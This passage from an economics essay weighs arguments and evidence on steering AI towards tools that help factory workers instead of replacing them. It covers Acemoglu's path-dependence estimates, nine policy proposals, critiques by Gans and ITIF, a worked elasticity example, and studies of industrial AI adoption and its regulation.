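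Suppose the two fields are equally promising but automation has n times as many past inventions. An automation researcher then produces n^δ times as many new inventions as a researcher in the other field, because there is more to build on. Acemoglu estimated δ, which measures path dependence, at 0.23 using patents from 66 countries between 1986 and 2015. If automation has twice as many past inventions, its researchers are therefore 2^0.23 ≈ 1.17 times as productive.

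But a field's success also makes its products cheaper, which reduces the profit from each new invention. In the model, an n-fold lead multiplies that profit by n^(−1/σ), where σ measures how easily producers can substitute between the workers or other inputs that go with each technology. Acemoglu estimates σ at 1.69, so a twofold lead multiplies the profit by 0.66. The return to a researcher in automation is then 1.17 × 0.66 = 0.78 times the return in the other field. This gives researchers a reason to move to the field that is behind, which shrinks the lead.

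Lock-in would require δ to exceed 1/σ, which is 0.59 here. The estimate is 0.23, well below that, so these data don't suggest that research is stuck in automation. Path dependence still makes other distortions worse. Acemoglu assumed that displaced workers lose 15 per cent of their wages on average and that inventors ignore this cost. He found that the best ratio of automation to other technology was 18 per cent below the actual one. With the same σ but no path dependence, the gap would be about 12 per cent.

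Acemoglu estimated a modest cost to society of about 1 per cent of consumption, which fell to 0.2 per cent when he assumed half the wage loss. Data on individual firms gave larger distortions, with losses of 2 to 3 per cent. He advises great caution about all these numbers, and the patents predate today's AI.

Knowledge from a leading field can also help a lagging one. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of Tesla's first prototype, a petrol car whose engine the engineers had replaced with batteries. He estimates that such borrowing is strong enough in US transport and electricity to prevent permanent lock-in to fossil fuels. But under one set of policies he modelled, half the transition would take 83 years in transport and 97 years in electricity.

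Data on energy patents can't measure how strong this effect is in AI, but AI assistants in factories clearly benefit from it, because a maintenance assistant can use a language model built mainly for other purposes. Companies that want to automate jobs may therefore pay for much of the research behind tools that help workers.

### The nine policies

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policy directions without separating policies on design from policies on use. The distinction matters because a change in design does not guarantee a change in use, or the reverse.

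| Proposal | What it would mainly change |
|---|---|
| Promote pro-worker AI in health care and education | Design and use |
| Build AI expertise in government | Design and use, through better purchasing and regulation |
| Fund research into AI that collaborates with people | Design |
| Hold prize competitions for developers | Design |
| Tax labour and machines more equally | Use, by changing what employers buy |
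| Enforce competition law more strictly | Design |
| Give workers more say over AI | Both, but mostly use |
| Protect workers' expertise from uncompensated use in training AI | Design |
| Loosen occupational licensing | Use, by changing who may do a task |

The proposal for health care and education relies on public spending. The US government's insurance programmes pay 43 per cent of the country's health bill, so they can create a market for particular tools, as the Air Force did for numerically controlled machines. The government buys much less assembly-line software, so the proposal would affect factories mainly through research that spreads from other sectors.

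Taxing labour and automation equally would affect factories directly. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the US tax code taxes hiring people much more heavily than investing in software that automates their work. The government could correct this without deciding which software is pro-worker. But if it did so by raising taxes on machines rather than cutting taxes on labour, it would also make useful equipment more expensive, including robots that do dangerous work.

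Stronger rights over expertise would matter most where employers record skilled workers and other firms can resell the recordings. Looser licensing would let junior workers use AI to do jobs now reserved for senior ones. This would lower prices and create opportunities, but it seems to conflict with the economists' own definition because it would make senior workers' expertise less scarce.

Espinal Maya's model directly addresses how one plant designs its jobs, which none of the nine does. In the model, a firm can escape the "automation trap" of poor job design and low skill through investment in education, a subsidy for better-designed jobs or a legal minimum standard for job design. The minimum standard is closest to the powers of a German works council, although those powers are much stronger over monitoring than over skill.

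### Is "pro-worker" a clear category?

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects that the definition contains a paradox. A pro-worker technology is supposed to expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people the same ability reduces its value. Education has this effect too. People who could read earned more when few others could, yet hardly anyone thinks that teaching everyone to read was bad for workers.

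The objection is largely right about the word "unambiguously". Acemoglu and colleagues claim only that expertise-levelling tools have winners and losers, not that they are bad. But hardly any technology will count as clearly pro-worker if it must have no losers among workers. An assistant that lets a hundred machine operators diagnose simple faults could do a lot of good even if it reduces the premium that five foremen earn. A government would do better to ask who gains and loses pay, authority or skill than to certify a product as pro-worker.

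Gans also doubts that the authors have identified what the market fails to price, and calls their policies a "laundry list". That criticism is fair for the proposal to increase AI expertise in government, which almost any policy would need, but less fair for tax reform. If a tax makes workers artificially expensive, or an employer ignores the losses of the workers it displaces, the market misprices labour, and economists can estimate by how much.

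ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) makes a broader attack, arguing that living standards rise because technology lets fewer people do the same work. It cites US government figures showing that about 66 per cent of workers displaced from long-held jobs had found new ones. Most of those who found full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. ITIF wants governments to pay for retraining instead of discouraging automation, and it points out that many of the jobs at risk are hard or extremely boring.

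These figures are compatible with Acemoglu's average wage loss of 15 per cent, because the people who do badly can lose much more than the others gain. About a third of displaced workers also had no job at the time of the survey. ITIF is right that technology should be judged by its effect on society and not only on one group of workers, but the $25 machine is still a bad purchase by that standard. Acemoglu and colleagues also say explicitly that nothing is fundamentally wrong with automation, so ITIF is partly attacking a position they don't hold.

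### When better tools reduce jobs

Augmentation can reduce employment even if every worker keeps her skill and judgement. Suppose a new tool raises output per worker by 25 per cent. Each unit now needs 1/1.25 = 0.8 times as much labour, and suppose its price also falls to 0.8 times the old one. The effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Sales are multiplied by 0.8^(−e), or 1.25^e. Dividing by the rise in output per worker gives the change in employment:

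employment factor = 1.25^e / 1.25 = 1.25^(e − 1).

An industry that starts with 1,000 workers making 100,000 units would change as follows.

| Price elasticity (e) | Units sold | Workers needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 111,800 | 894 | −11% |
| 1 | 125,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 139,800 | 1,118 | +12% |

If firms keep the old price and take the savings as profit, sales stay at 100,000 and the industry needs only 800 workers. Employment therefore depends on competition between sellers as well as on the tool.

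The formula gives the same result whether the tool helps a technician diagnose faults or dictates each step of a repair, provided output rises equally. Unions that want to protect both skill and jobs therefore have to bargain for them separately. Acemoglu and colleagues' own example, an assistant at the electrical company Schneider Electric, shows the problem. It reportedly halves the time engineers need to write maintenance reports. If reports take up a fifth of their week, each engineer can do about 11 per cent more work. With an elasticity of 0.5, the company would then need about 5 per cent fewer engineers.

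One factory can also gain jobs while its industry loses them. If it is the only one with the tool, it can cut its price and take customers from its rivals, so its sales respond strongly to the lower price. Once its rivals have the tool too, only the industry's total sales matter.

Research on industrial robots has found both job gains and job losses. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, a 2026 review, describes Japanese evidence that cheaper robots increased employment in the industries that adopted them, because output grew. In another study it covers, each additional robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, but total local employment did not fall because service jobs replaced them. Older workers kept their jobs, and much of the adjustment came from fewer young people entering manufacturing, which left fewer newcomers to learn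 from the older workers.

### What AI has done in factories so far

The most detailed evidence on AI in factories comes from US Census Bureau surveys. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used data for 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity fell before it rose. At first, productivity was 1.33 per cent lower in plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference. Plants that used AI also built up more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs.

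A different method gave a much larger loss, about 44 per cent. McElheran and colleagues warn that this estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the right skills, not to digitally advanced plants that were ready for it.

Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss coincided with abandoning management practices that had worked well, many of them associated with lean production. This resembles the problem of digital instructions replacing improvements made on the shop floor, although the surveys don't show which practices the AI displaced at any particular plant.

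The longer-term results were better. Over four years, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 per cent, while manufacturing employment as a whole fell by 1.5 per cent. Younger plants also had faster growth in output per worker. These results apply only to firms that survived, some of which may have grown by taking customers from others. McElheran and colleagues couldn't follow individual workers, so the people who lost jobs early on may not be the ones who benefited later.

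The data are also old for such a fast-changing technology. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2026), a related study of about 28,500 plants, found that only 22.8 per cent used any AI in 2021, before language-model assistants were widely available.

Evidence from Europe is more favourable. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. The study uses adoption rates among similar American firms to predict adoption in Europe, in order to separate the effect of AI from the tendency of successful firms to buy it. AI raised output per worker by 4 per cent without reducing employment at the firms that adopted it, and their workers earned more. The gains went mainly to medium-sized and large firms. The sample includes all industries except finance, so the 4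 per cent is not an estimate for factories.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no significant link between AI use and revenue per employee among the largest listed American companies. But deep adoption outside the technology sector had reached only 5.7 per cent by 2025, and revenue per employee is a crude measure because it can change with prices.

Together, these studies give little support to the idea that AI had caused factory employment to collapse by the time of the research. They also can't settle the case for steering AI towards workers, because they measure how much firms used AI, not whether it advised workers or replaced their judgement. A plant could raise output and keep its headcount while still turning skilled jobs into dull ones.

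### Can governments know early enough?

A government that wants to steer AI faces the Collingridge dilemma. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) turns this dilemma into a formal argument against early intervention. The model has two versions of a technology, either of which may be harmful, and people find out only by using them. Suppose each has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful. If half of all industries use one version for a while and no harm appears, the chance that it is harmful falls to 25 per cent. The unused version stays at 40 per cent, so a regulator who switches to it may be choosing something worse.

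Gans concludes that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Firms that expect to pay will take possible harm into account when they choose what to develop. He also finds that putting more research into the leading technology can be better than diversifying, because that technology may improve so much that its benefits outweigh the harm.

He accepts that waiting has drawbacks. Light-water nuclear reactors became dominant after being chosen for submarines, although heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. By the time people worried about safety, the alternatives had fallen far behind.

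The argument fits some harms to factory workers badly. In Gans's model, widespread use without visible harm is reassuring, but it would reveal little about deskilling, which takes time to appear. Liability would also be hard to apply, since a worker can't easily prove what she would have learned with a different tool. And the model has a single representative consumer, so cheaper goods can make up for any harm, whereas in a real factory customers may get the lower prices while machinists lose their skills.

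Regulators also cannot simply ask developers what they know. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that developers often disagree with regulators about how far a technology should go, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly. Sometimes developers don't know what they will learn either.

One response is to limit the pace of a technology's expansion without choosing its direction. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) shows mathematically that a cap on how fast a technology can expand, adjusted as people learn more, gives the best guarantee against the worst outcomes. A manufacturer might, for example, try a monitoring system at two plants for a year before installing it at twenty. The trial would delay any benefits, and a year is probably too short to detect deskilling.

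In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu replies that governments can correct known distortions without picking winners. He thinks the market is best at experimenting but needs prices that reflect costs to other people. Unlike a subsidy for a particular kind of assistant, equal taxes on labour and machines fit this approach well. Some harms, such as surveillance through named records, can also be foreseen without experiments.

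The case for early action is therefore strongest for correcting biased prices, restricting foreseeable surveillance and paying for trials of neglected tools, and much weaker for choosing one design for every factory.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that steering technology is more useful where governments are bad at supporting people who lose income. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefits of steering first increase, but beyond a certain point they decline and governments do better to redistribute income. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that steering should then focus more on people's well-being than on their productivity. By that standard, a robot that spares workers years of overhead drilling could deserve support even if it makes nobody's expertise more valuable.
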